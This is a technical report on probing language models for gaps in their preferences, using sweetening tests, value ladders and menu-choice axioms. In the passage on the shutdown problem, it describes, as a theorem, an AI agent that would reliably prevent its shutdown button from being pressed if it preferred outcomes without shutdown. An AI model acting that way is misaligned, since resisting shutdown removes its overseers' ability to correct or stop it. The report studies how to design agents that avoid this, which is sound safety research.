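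- When complicated formulas with unknown terms replaced some of the payments, about half said they did not know.
- People tended to call gambles equal when their payments were similar, and said they did not know when the payments were further apart.

The last result is what we would expect if the models had preferential gaps, which should be most common between options with different strengths. But the results with hidden payments show that "I don't know" can also mean that the question leaves out a relevant fact, and we can't distinguish this from a gap by the answer alone.

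When people had stated a preference in the free round, they picked the same gamble 86% of the time in the forced round. They picked the other gamble the remaining 14% of the time, and these reversals were most common for the gambles that other people said they could not rank (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment). Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of choices in the forced round, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences in the free round.

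Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. If so, 98% of the participants had incomplete preferences, compared with the 39% who said they did. The 98% figure is much less reliable, because people with complete preferences also make mistakes and change their minds, and almost anyone will do so at least once over 50 questions.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models. If neutral answers reflect real difficulty in comparing options, the pairs that get them should also be those where the forced answer changes with the wording. Mahajan and colleagues have published their models' answers, so anyone could check this for the 16 values. The same data could be used to test whether "equal" means exact indifference. Exact indifference is transitive, so a model that calls privacy equal to justice and justice equal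 to truthfulness should also call privacy equal to truthfulness. If it ranks privacy higher, at least one of its "equal" answers does not mean indifference.

Another approach is to let people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021, *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*) gave 138 people 50 menus of gift-card bundles, each worth £20, and let them tick as many bundles as they liked. At the end, a computer picked one menu for each person. Those who had ticked everything on it received a random bundle. The others chose a bundle from it, but lost money if they had not ticked that bundle earlier. Ticking everything therefore risked leaving people with a bundle they liked less, unless they were indifferent.

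When a menu offered two bundles, people ticked both 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came close to maximising a utility function, and for 83% of these participants the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie. This is good evidence that exact ties are common enough to justify a separate answer for them. But nobody could decline to choose, so a person who could not compare two bundles might also have ticked both. Treating these answers as indifference already assumes that the person's preferences are complete.

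### Paying not to choose

When declining is free, an indifferent agent has no reason either to choose or to decline. Any mixture of answers is therefore compatible with indifference, so neutral answers are hard to interpret. Danan's experiment on postponed choices solved this by paying people a small bonus for committing early. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) solved it by charging people who put off a decision.

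Their participants saw menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One was wireless, for example, but came from a less familiar brand. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they chose.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
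|---|---|---|
| Money to start with | £7 | £8 |
| Cost of having deferred | £1 | £0.50 |
| Cost of changing an earlier choice | £4 | £6 |
| Could try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |

The costs applied only to winners and to the menu that the researchers had picked. In the second experiment, with 26 menus and a one-in-four chance of winning, deferring once cost about half a penny on average. That still gives an indifferent person a reason to choose, since she would be just as happy with either headset and would keep the money.

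According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of people who could defer did so. People who could defer generally made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. For most of those who deferred, a model in which people have incomplete preferences, and choose only when one headset is at least as good as all the others, fitted their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. People who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

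Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot show that preferences are incomplete. In the first experiment, people may have paid £1 for the chance to try the headsets. In the second, they learned nothing new by waiting, but someone who expected to change her mind might still have deferred to avoid the £6 charge. Half a penny is also so little that some people may have paid it to avoid thinking. Still, both experiments point the same way, which matters because the first explanation does not apply to the second experiment.

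A small cost affects various kinds of agent differently:

| Agent | Declining is free | Declining has a small cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one option | Chooses it | Chooses it |
| Is exactly indifferent | Might do either | Chooses |
| Has a gap and would rather not choose | Declines | Declines |
| Has a gap but does not mind choosing | Might do either | Chooses, using its tie-break |
| Has learned to avoid the question | Declines | Probably declines |

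Charging agents to postpone a choice therefore rules out indifference as their reason for postponing, but it also misses some gaps in their preferences. An agent can lack a preference between two options without wanting to postpone the choice, and then it has no reason to pay.

So far, researchers have let language models decline to choose without penalty. Mahajan and colleagues attached no penalty to a neutral answer, and neither did Schuster and Dickerson and their co-authors. It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty, because a model does not keep the money or receive the kayak. Researchers could specify that a model that declines gets one of the two options at random and $5 less. They could make declining more work, for example by requiring ten further answers. Or they could give the model a task in which it tries to collect points, and deduct one whenever it declines.

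Researchers would have to show that the model in question treats whatever they use as a drawback. For example, they could offer it a choice between a kayak and the same kayak with ten more questions to answer. If the model does not reliably pick the kayak alone, the extra questions are not a drawback to it. Lives saved might work better than money or effort, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models almost always assign more utility to saving more lives of the same kind. But models are also likely to have learned to avoid questions about saving lives.

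### Explaining a neutral answer

Gerasimou, one of the economists behind the headset experiments, argues in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (2016) that people may decline to choose because they cannot compare the options, find none of them good enough, or face too many to consider. The last reason should matter little with only two options, unless their descriptions are long.

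An anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, which Gerasimou quotes, shows how to tell the first two apart. Schelling went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop, so he cannot have disliked both. More generally, if an agent accepts each of two options when it is offered alone, but takes nothing when it can have either, the problem is comparing them.

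Gerasimou turns this into a criterion for separating indifference from indecision. An agent is indifferent between x and y if, whenever both are available and it is willing to take one, it is also willing to take the other. It is undecided if it never takes either while the other is available. The criterion assumes that the agent chooses only when it finds an option at least as good as every other. An agent that sometimes uses a fixed rule to choose between options it can't compare would appear to have a preference between them.

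For language models we have to add two explanations, missing information and trained caution. Each explanation of a neutral answer predicts something different in a follow-up question:

| Explanation | Follow-up question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained caution | Same topic, but one option is plainly better | Still neutral |
| Missing information | Same pair, with the missing facts supplied | Chooses |
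| Dislike of both options | Each option alone, with the right to refuse it | Refuses both |
| Exact indifference | Same pair, with a small cost for declining | Chooses |

Suppose a model declines to choose between a job as an accountant and one as a clown. If it has a gap in its preferences, it should still pick the plainly better option when offered the same accountancy job at two different salaries. It should stay neutral between the original jobs when given all the facts, including hours and colleagues, and accept either job over unemployment. If it would rather not choose, it should also stay neutral when doing so carries a small penalty. None of these controls is expensive, but neither Mahajan and colleagues nor Dickerson and colleagues ran the full set.

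In the abstract comparisons of values, many of the neutral answers are probably due to missing information, because the question describes no situation and the model is allowed to answer that it depends on the situation. Trained caution may explain some of the rest. The 16 values come from principles that developers want their models to respect, so a model may have learned not to place one above another.

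The dilemmas contain more facts, but their extreme results are the least informative. If a model answers neutrally in nearly all of 3,000 dilemmas, as the Mistral 3 8B variants did, it is hard to believe that the two actions were incomparable every time. Llama models mostly picked an action in the same dilemmas. Differences this large look like differences in answering style. A model with preferential gaps should decline some comparisons and answer others on the same topic, in the same format and with the same amount of detail. The best candidates for such gaps are therefore pairs that a model declines to compare in every wording and answer order, when its overall neutral rate is well away from both 0% and 100%.

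## Improving one option slightly to detect a gap

Neutral answers are informative only if a model reports its preferences accurately. A sweetening probe instead tests whether improving one option of an evenly split pair changes the model's choices. If the model valued the two options exactly equally, any clear improvement should lead it to choose the improved one. If the model has a gap between them, its choices may stay evenly split.

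### The small-improvement argument

The test comes from an argument philosophers use to show that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better than the other. The choice between accountancy and clowning was one example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives another, from Joseph Raz, in which someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

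The philosopher Ruth Chang gave the argument its name, the Small Improvement Argument. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets it out in steps:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, so they are not equally good.
5. A is therefore not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

Philosophers applied the argument to preferences before they applied it to value. According to Chang, Leonard Savage used related premises in 1954 as a behavioural test to distinguish preference from indifference, which is close to how we would use them on a language model. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a pattern with four items, in which someone prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but has no preference between A and B, A+ and B, or A and B+. The would-be clown's preferences fit this pattern.

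Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and find neither better, so you add whipped cream to the pie. If you aren't sure the cream improved it, you add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie definitely tastes better than it did. You may still find it no better than the sorbet.

In a test based on this example, we can enlarge the improvement until the agent clearly notices it, but we should keep the standard of comparison fixed. Chang warns that adding an arbitrary extra, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, may introduce something that had no bearing on the original comparison. Improving the pie itself is therefore safer than adding a dollar to it.

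### Ignorance, vagueness and transitivity

One objection is that the person doesn't know which option is better. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) attributes a version of this to Donald Regan, who holds that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all three judgements the argument starts from. Such a person should conclude only that she is uncertain. Chang replies that you have authority over what tastes better to you, so no missing fact explains why the choice is hard.

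We can't assume that a language model has this kind of authority over its preferences. But uncertainty alone would not make an agent ignore a small improvement. If the would-be clown didn't know which of her two utility functions was right and acted on their average, a $500 raise would break the tie between the jobs. She would ignore the raise only if she handled her uncertainty differently, such as by acting on whichever estimate came to mind.

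A second objection is that the ranking is vague. Counting the hairs of someone who is borderline bald does not settle whether they are bald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome, James Griffin and others think hard comparisons are similar, in that one option is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so ruling out vagueness takes a separate argument. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) defends her own view that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

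A choice experiment is unlikely to settle this dispute, because an agent with a vague ranking could make the same choices as one that finds two options on a par. If a model treated two options as on a par, its preferences would be incomplete by the definition used here, since it would neither prefer one nor be exactly indifferent. If its ranking were vague, a defender of completeness could insist that the model did rank the options even though there was no fact about how it ranked them, but this would not make its choices easier to predict.

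*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* raises a third problem, which matters more for a behavioural test. Step 4 relies on transitivity, so someone convinced that preferences are complete can accept the same three judgements and reject transitivity instead. On this view, A and B are equal because neither is better, yet A+ is better than A and not better than B. The judgements are therefore compatible with either incomplete or intransitive preferences.

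A model that ignores small improvements would therefore have preferences that are incomplete or intransitive, but the probe would not show which. The low rates of preference cycles in earlier studies make incompleteness the more plausible explanation. They do not rule out intransitivity, because a model can avoid cycles among its majority choices and still treat ties intransitively. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* describes an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in small-improvement cases.

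### A protocol for language models

Suppose a model chooses about equally often between receiving a kayak and receiving a horse. The argument suggests the following test:

1. Repeat the comparison with fresh trials, since many pairs that split evenly in the first 20 trials will have done so by luck.
2. Describe a better kayak and a better horse. Enlarge each improvement until the model picks the improved version over the original nearly every time, in both listing orders.
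3. Compare the better kayak with the original horse, and the better horse with the original kayak. These are the cross pairs.
4. If the model still splits evenly on both, enlarge the improvements until it stops. The size of the improvement needed indicates how wide the gap is.

Researchers should sample at a temperature of 1.0 or read the token probabilities directly, because a temperature of 0 hides close calls.

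The probe would still miss the gaps of an agent that uses a fixed rule to choose when it has a gap, like agent (c). Such an agent splits its choices evenly only when its rule scores two options equally. Any improvement to one option then makes the agent choose it, so the agent would look just like an indifferent one.

### Why improving one option is not enough

If the test leaves out the better horse, a Thurstonian model can explain an unchanged split without any gap, as it did when clowning had a very large variance.

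Suppose the utilities of the kayak and the better kayak each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their means are 0.5 apart. The mean for the horse lies midway between them, but its standard deviation is 10. The formula gives:

- better kayak over kayak: Φ(0.5/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(3.54) = 99.98%
- better kayak over horse: Φ(0.25/√(0.1² + 10²)) = Φ(0.025) = 51%

The model clearly distinguishes the improved option from the original, but the improvement barely changes how often it chooses that option over the horse. Distinguishing a 51% choice rate from 50% would take about 10,000 trials. An agent with complete preferences but a very noisy valuation of horses would therefore look like an agent with a gap in its preferences.

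Improving the horse shows the difference. If the better horse is just as noisy as the original, its mean must be about 28 units higher for the model to pick it over the original 97.7% of the time. The improvement has to be this large because of the same noise that hid the small improvement to the kayak. The model would then also pick the better horse over the original kayak 99.8% of the time.

### What improving both options can rule out

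If A+ beats A and B+ beats B at least 97.7% of the time each, a Thurstonian model with any means and variances must predict either that A+ beats B at least 92% of the time or that B+ beats A at least 92% of the time. The proof is this report's own and uses the fact that 97.7% is Φ(2).

Write μ for each option's mean and σ² for its variance, and define four square roots:

- p = √(σ²(A) + σ²(A+))
- q = √(σ²(B) + σ²(B+))
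- r = √(σ²(A+) + σ²(B))
- s = √(σ²(B+) + σ²(A))

1. Since A+ beats A with a probability of at least Φ(2), μ(A+) − μ(A) ≥ 2p. In the same way, μ(B+) − μ(B) ≥ 2q.
2. The mean differences in the two cross pairs are μ(A+) − μ(B) and μ(B+) − μ(A). Their sum equals the sum of the two differences in step 1, so it is at least 2(p + q).
3. Let V be the sum of all four variances. Then p² + q² = V and r² + s² = V.
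4. It follows that p + q ≥ √V and r + s ≤ √(2V).
5. If both cross frequencies were below Φ(√2), the mean differences would be below √2·r and √2·s. Their sum would be below √2(r + s), which is at most 2√V.
6. But by steps 2 and 4, the sum is at least 2√V. At least one cross frequency must therefore be Φ(√2) or more, which is about 92%.

No guarantee above about 92% would hold in general. Suppose A and A+ each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 2.83 apart, while B and B+ have no noise and nearly equal values midway between those means. Both cross frequencies are then almost exactly 92%. If all four variances are equal, the guarantee rises to 97.7%.

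The same proof works for other thresholds:

| A+ over A and B+ over B, at least | A+ over B or B+ over A, at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 97.7% | 92% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% |

An agent that has a gap and flips a coin would pick the improved version over the original every time but split about 50 to 50 on both cross pairs. Twenty trials per cross pair are enough to distinguish this agent from one that fits the Thurstonian model and meets the 97.7% condition. If we report a gap only when the improved option wins at most 15 of 20 trials in both cross pairs, we would detect the coin-flipper's gap about 99% of the time and wrongly report a gap for the Thurstonian agent less than 2% of the time.

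Confirming that the condition holds takes more trials. Even if A+ beats A in 20 trials out of 20, the true frequency could easily be 90%. To be 95% confident that it is at least 97.7%, researchers would need A+ to win about 130 independent trials in a row. They need far fewer trials if they can read the model's token probabilities.

### What else could keep both splits even

A position effect could also produce two even splits, since a model that always answers "A" scores 50% on every pair. Requiring the improved version to beat the original in both listing orders excludes that model. It also excludes any complete ranking with a position effect of constant size. If both improvements outweigh the position effect, then by the sum in step 2, the difference in at least one cross pair does too, so one option in that pair would win in both orders.

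Shared noise is harder to rule out. The Thurstonian formula assumes that the utilities of the kayak and the better kayak vary independently, but the utility the model assigns to kayaks in general might rise and fall from one run to the next. The model would then always choose the better kayak over the original, because their utilities move together, but its choice between either kayak and either horse could change from run to run. Both cross pairs could split nearly evenly even though the model has a complete ranking in every run. Chawla and colleagues' results with mixtures of orderings make this a realistic possibility.

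Whether such a model has a gap depends on how we define preference. *The Shutdown Problem* defines it by behaviour, and by that definition the model has a gap, because small improvements do not make it choose either option reliably. If preferences are judgements, the model has complete preferences that keep changing.

One way to separate the two is to ask about both cross pairs in a single run. A model with a complete and transitive ranking in that run cannot pick the original horse over the better kayak and also pick the original kayak over the better horse. It would have to rank the original horse above the better kayak, the better kayak above the original kayak, the original kayak above the better horse, and the better horse above the original horse, which is a cycle. A model that flips a coin for each answer would make both picks in a quarter of runs. However, a language model's first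 answer is part of its input for the second, so its answers may be more consistent than if the questions were asked in separate runs.

### Ladders with seven rungs

None of the studies of language models discussed so far improved both options of an evenly split pair. *Incoherent Values?*, from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, improved one option in several steps. It took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a "value ladder" of seven descriptions: the original, three worse versions and three better ones.

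The original outcome in one ladder is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The lowest rung describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest describes happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. The duration is always ten minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways. For each ladder, it had to prefer the higher rung in at least 95% of comparisons and put all seven rungs in the intended order after they were shuffled. It also judged whether each step was a legitimate improvement in the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed all three checks.

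The check on individual steps was lenient because the researchers wanted strong evidence of a flaw before removing a ladder. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had all six steps rated clean by a clear margin, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders and acknowledge that some neighbouring rungs may be effectively equivalent.

They tested 16 configurations of models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Each model first compared the rungs of every ladder with each other, once in each listing order. On average, the models chose the higher rung 97.3% of the time. (This excludes the base version of GLM-4.5, a model without the usual training after pre-training, which did not take this test.)

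Each model then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, such as "1 alligator is saved from death", ten times in each order. This produced a curve of seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with a statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed the strict test if the win rate never fell from one rung to the next. On average, only 59.5% of curves passed.

For example, GLM-4.5 became less likely to choose a person's happiness over the alligator at two steps up in happiness, including the step to the highest rung. According to *Incoherent Values?*, such drops reveal preference cycles, because the same models usually choose the higher rung when comparing the two directly.

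### Model size and reasoning

The pass rates varied widely:

| Model | Strict test, reasoning off | Strict test, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | Not available |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | Not available |
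| Mistral Small | Not tested | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | Not tested |

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. The researchers conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. If so, size would be a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

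Reasoning raised the pass rate by 2 to 33 percentage points in five of the six models tested with and without reasoning, but lowered it by 9 points in GLM-4.5. The three largest gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family. The effect of reasoning is not directly comparable across families, because the listed output limit with reasoning was 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the others.

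The strict test is demanding, since a single dip fails the whole curve. The study therefore used three softer measures:

- **Fit to a monotone curve.** The researchers found the closest curve that only rises or only falls. It explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average.
- **Trend across the rungs.** A Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for an ordered increase across groups, found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of curves.
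- **Prediction of new choices.** A regression using the rung and the comparison statement predicted held-out choices with an average AUC of 91.8%. (AUC is the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen trial that the rung won than to one that it lost.) When the researchers shuffled the rungs, the figure fell to 66.4%.

The models' choices therefore clearly depend on the quality of the options, and low pass rates do not mean that the ladders had no effect. But a model's choices can respond to improvement across a ladder even if its preferences have a gap on part of it, just as salary can affect the would-be clown's choice despite a gap over some range of salaries.

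The scores for different subjects are less reliable. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for "life and species" but only 39% for personal freedom. The researchers argue that generic imprecision would not be concentrated in some subjects, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. However, "life and species" had only four ladders, personal freedom three, and religion one, so a few awkwardly worded ladders could account for much of the difference.

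### Flat curves and reversals

A curve can pass the strict test without rising at all. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves passed, the highest share of any configuration, but only 58.0% showed a significant upward trend, the lowest share. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a significant upward trend. Its pass rate is high partly because improving an option often left its choices unchanged.

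The meaning of a flat curve depends on its height. If the model picks the alligator over every rung of the happiness ladder, the curve stays at 0%, which suggests a clear preference. If there is a gap, we would expect the curve to stay near 50% even as the option clearly improves. According to the study, most win rates are near 0 or 1, so many of the flat curves probably reflect clear preferences, and we can't infer from Opus's low trend score that it has many gaps.

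A model with a gap could also pass or fail the strict test, depending on how it chooses when it has no preference. If it always picks the first-listed option, averaging over both orders gives exactly 50% on every rung, so the curve never falls and the model passes. If it picks at random in every trial, the curve nearly always fails. By this report's calculation, only about 0.2% of curves made from seven independent sets of 20 fair coin flips would never fall.

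That 0.2% does not apply directly to the study, which used a temperature of 0. At that setting, ten repetitions of the same prompt mostly give the same answer, so they are not independent. If the answers were perfectly repeatable, each win rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that gave an arbitrary fixed answer for each rung and listing order would then pass about 3% of the time. The average pass rate was far above both 0.2% and 3%, so the models were not answering most comparisons arbitrarily.

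The lack of independence also affects the trend test, which counts every trial as new evidence. A single changed answer, repeated ten times, can look like a reliable effect. The 77.2% may therefore be too high.

The researchers say that a coherent model would pass nearly always, but this holds only if its answers contain little noise. Their example of a coherent curve rises through 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90%. If those were an agent's true choice frequencies and we measured each with 20 independent trials, the measured curve would contain a dip more than half the time. The very low score of the GLM-4.5 base model may have a similar explanation. The study scored it from probabilities, which are almost never equal, so a tiny dip on a nearly flat stretch was enough to fail a curve.

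Large, repeatable falls are stronger evidence of incoherence. Suppose a model reliably chooses the fourth rung over the alligator, the alligator over the fifth rung, and the fifth rung over the fourth. If these choices all reflect preferences, the model has a preference cycle. But if it has no preference between the alligator and either rung, the two answers involving the alligator are only tie-breaks, and its preferences could be transitive but incomplete. As in the reversed small-improvement argument, the choices show that the model's preferences cannot be both complete and transitive.

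### How to reanalyse the ladders

The study's appendix defines measures that would help separate these cases, but its results tables don't include them. One measure is the number of drops between neighbouring rungs that are too large to be explained by sampling error. Another is the number of curves that reliably cross 50% in both directions. Both would need adjusting because the trials are not independent.

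Using the existing answers, researchers could sort the curves as follows:

| Shape of the curve | Most natural reading | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Always near 0% or 100% | Clear preference | None, since the pair was never close |
| Rises steeply through 50% | Complete preferences, or a narrow gap | Add finer steps around the crossing |
| Stays near 50% over several rungs | Gap | See whether position decides the answers |
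| Falls in both listing orders | Incoherence, or an arbitrary tie-break | Repeat in other wordings |

A fall is more likely to reflect a cyclic preference if it keeps the same direction in every wording, and more likely to be a tie-break if its direction changes with the wording.

The results should also show whether the model clearly distinguishes the rungs on a flat stretch. An average accuracy of 97.3% within ladders does not establish this, because most of the 21 pairs in a ladder are at least two rungs apart. If all the errors were in the six neighbouring pairs, accuracy on those pairs would be only about 91%. Comparing the fourth rung with the sixth instead of the fifth would give an improvement that the model is more likely to recognise.

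Sorting the curves would still leave only one side improved, since the 30 statements stay fixed. To improve both sides, researchers could compare the ladders with each other. The 100 ladders make 4,950 pairs, and asking about each pair of original outcomes 20 times would take 99,000 questions, less than a quarter of the 420,000 that the study asked each model. The full set cost $18.83 for GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning, so this first round would cost about $4 for a similar model. For pairs that split evenly, higher rungs of the two ladders could then serve as A+ and B+.

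### Testing the test on agents with known gaps

A deployed model might show no gaps because it has none, or because the probe misses them. To find out which, researchers need to test the probe on agents known to have gaps.

Thornley's proposal for agents that do not interfere with their shutdown button would supply some. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem behind the proposal. An agent can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it. Under six assumptions, including transitivity, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers some outcome it expects with the button unpressed to one it expects with the button pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button itself.

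The agent therefore needs to lack a preference between such outcomes if it is to leave the button alone. If it were exactly indifferent, a slight improvement to the outcome with the button unpressed would make it prefer that outcome, and it would begin to resist shutdown. If it had a preferential gap instead, it could still lack a preference after the improvement.

Suppose we train an agent of this kind in a game where it collects coins. It should prefer five coins to four before an early shutdown, and seven to six before a late one. But it should have no preference between four coins with an early shutdown and six with a late one, even if we add a coin to either option. A working probe would show the agent choosing the extra coin almost every time in the first two comparisons, and splitting its choices evenly when one option has an early shutdown and the other a late one.

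A test closer to the original questions would train language models to imitate different kinds of agent. One model could learn from the choices of an agent that has gaps in its preferences and flips a coin when it meets one, another from an agent with complete preferences and independent noise, and a third from an agent whose ranking changes from run to run. Dickerson and colleagues used only a few thousand fine-tuning examples to change how often small models chose a coin flip, so this training may not need much data. The probe would have to use options that did not appear in training, because the models might otherwise have only memorised how often to pick each one.

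If researchers ran the probe without knowing which model was which, they could estimate how often it misses a gap and how often it detects one that isn't there. The third model would be the most useful check, because improving both options isn't enough to distinguish a gap from a ranking that keeps changing.

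## Larger menus and sequences of choices

The sweetening probe offers two options at a time, but we could instead put the kayak (A), the better kayak (A+) and the horse (B) on one menu. An agent that is indifferent between the original kayak and the horse should take the better kayak. An agent with a preferential gap between them should not take the original kayak, because a better version is available, but it may still take the horse. Eliaz and Ok use patterns like this to separate indifference from indecision, which can't be done with choices from a single pair.

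### One word in an axiom

Their theory describes an agent by all the options it would be willing to choose from a menu. Write C(S) for these options when the menu is S. Write x R y if there is some menu containing both x and y from which the agent would be willing to choose x. The standard consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference:

- If x is on the menu S, and x R y for **some** y in C(S), then x is in C(S).

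Eliaz and Ok weaken it to the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate it in a form that differs by one word:

- If x is on the menu S, and x R y for **every** y in C(S), then x is in C(S).

Under the standard axiom, an option on a menu must be choosable if the agent chooses it from some menu that also contains one of the options chosen here. Under the weaker axiom, it must be choosable only if this is true for each of the options chosen here. Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, links the weaker axiom to a rule under which nothing the agent chooses is worse than anything else on the menu, and everything it rejects is worse than something it chooses.

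The kayaks and the horse show the difference:

| Menu | A and B exactly equal | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A or B | A or B |
| {A, A+} | A+ | A+ |
| {A+, B} | A+ | A+ or B |
| {A, A+, B} | A+ | A+ or B |

The choices in the last column violate the standard axiom. The agent is willing to take A when the alternative is B, and to take B from the full menu, so the axiom requires it to be willing to take A from the full menu as well. The weaker axiom does not require this, because the agent would also have to be willing to take A when the alternative is A+, and it never is.

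The first row is the same in both columns, so the third option is needed to tell them apart. In this theory, an agent is indifferent between two options only if it ranks them the same way against everything else. A gap shows up when some other option, such as an improved version of one of them, beats one but not the other. If an agent had no strict preferences, the theory would count it as indifferent between all its options, even if it had never ranked any of them.

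Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment*, build choice sets like C(S) from a language model's answers, but their method rules out incomplete preferences. They ask about each pair in both orders and count conflicting answers as a tie. A pair would go unranked only if both answers were unusable, and they assume this does not happen. Completeness is a design goal here rather than a finding, because they want an in-car assistant to choose rationally for its user.

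### Predicted frequencies

A language model usually gives one answer per trial, so we have to infer C(S) from repeated trials. The table compares two agents with complete preferences and one whose preferences have a gap. B+ is the better horse.

The first agent follows the Thurstonian formula with a variance of 0.5 for every option. It values A and B equally on average, and each improvement adds 2 to that average. The second is the agent from the previous section whose valuation of horses is very noisy. The third has a gap in its preferences. It rules out any option if it prefers another on the menu, then picks at random from the rest with equal probability.

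| Menu | Complete, equal noise | Complete, very noisy horses | Gap and coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A 50%, B 50% | A 49%, B 51% | A 50%, B 50% |
| {A, A+} | A+ 98%, A 2% | A+ 100% | A+ 100% |
| {A+, B} | A+ 98%, B 2% | A+ 51%, B 49% | A+ 50%, B 50% |
| {A, A+, B} | A+ 96%, A 2%, B 2% | A+ 51%, B 49% | A+ 50%, B 50% |
| {A, B, B+} | B+ 96%, A 2%, B 2% | B+ 98%, B 2% | A 50%, B+ 50% |

As with pairs, improving only the kayak would not reveal the noisy horses. If both three-option menus are used, 20 trials of each are enough to tell the agent with the gap from the others. In about 99% of such tests, that agent picks B at least five times from the first menu and A at least five times from the second. Each of the other agents almost always falls short of five on at least one of these counts.

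The pairs {A, A+} and {A+, B} already provide much of this evidence. The larger menus test whether the same explanation holds when the options appear together. If a model chooses A+ and B equally often when offered only those two, but almost never chooses B once A is added, a gap in its preferences and a random choice between the options cannot fully explain its behavior.

### When random choices reveal a gap

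Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the theory to repeated choices. They ask when an agent behaves as if it had a fixed, possibly incomplete preference relation and sometimes chose an option exactly when nothing on the menu was strictly better. They prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- **Stochastic Chernoff axiom.** If the agent sometimes chooses an option from a menu, it also sometimes chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it.
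- **Stochastic Condorcet axiom.** Take any option on a menu. If the agent sometimes chooses it in a pair with each of the options it sometimes chooses from the full menu, then it sometimes chooses it from the full menu too.

If the second condition still holds with "one" in place of "each", indifference could explain all the randomness. One of their examples has the same frequencies as the last column of the table. They conclude that no agent with complete preferences could produce these frequencies by randomising only among its best options.

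These conditions depend only on whether an agent ever chooses an option, so taken literally, they are useless for language models. Buchanan and Foster point out that the sampling rule gives every token some probability at any temperature above 0, so with enough trials a model would choose every option from every menu. It would then count as indifferent between an asteroid impact and $500,000. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge the general problem and describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

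Ignoring rare choices, say those below 5%, creates a different error. Suppose an agent with complete preferences values the horse (B) halfway between the two kayaks, 1 above A and 1 below A+, with the same noise as before. It picks A+ over A 98% of the time, but A+ over B and B over A only 84% of the time. From the full menu, it picks A+ in 83% of trials, B in 15% and A in 1%. The 5% cut-off excludes A but not B, so the result looks like a gap. Researchers therefore need to use the choice frequencies and to improve both the kayak and the horse.

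The agent must also break its ties at random. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a technical report from a small company, Alonso (2026) tested 42 models on choices between two ordinary words, neither meant to be correct. The title suggests that models do not choose at random in such cases. If a model always took the horse (B) when it had no preference, it would pick B every time from {A, A+, B}, and we would see no sign of a gap in its preferences.

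### An option that is everyone's second choice

The menu {A, A+, B} does not rule out a ranking that changes from run to run, which was also the hardest alternative for the sweetening probe to rule out. A model that ranks both kayaks above the horse in half its runs and below it in the other half will choose A+ half the time, B half the time and A never. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a broad class of choice models with randomly varying utilities behaves as if maximising an incomplete preference relation.

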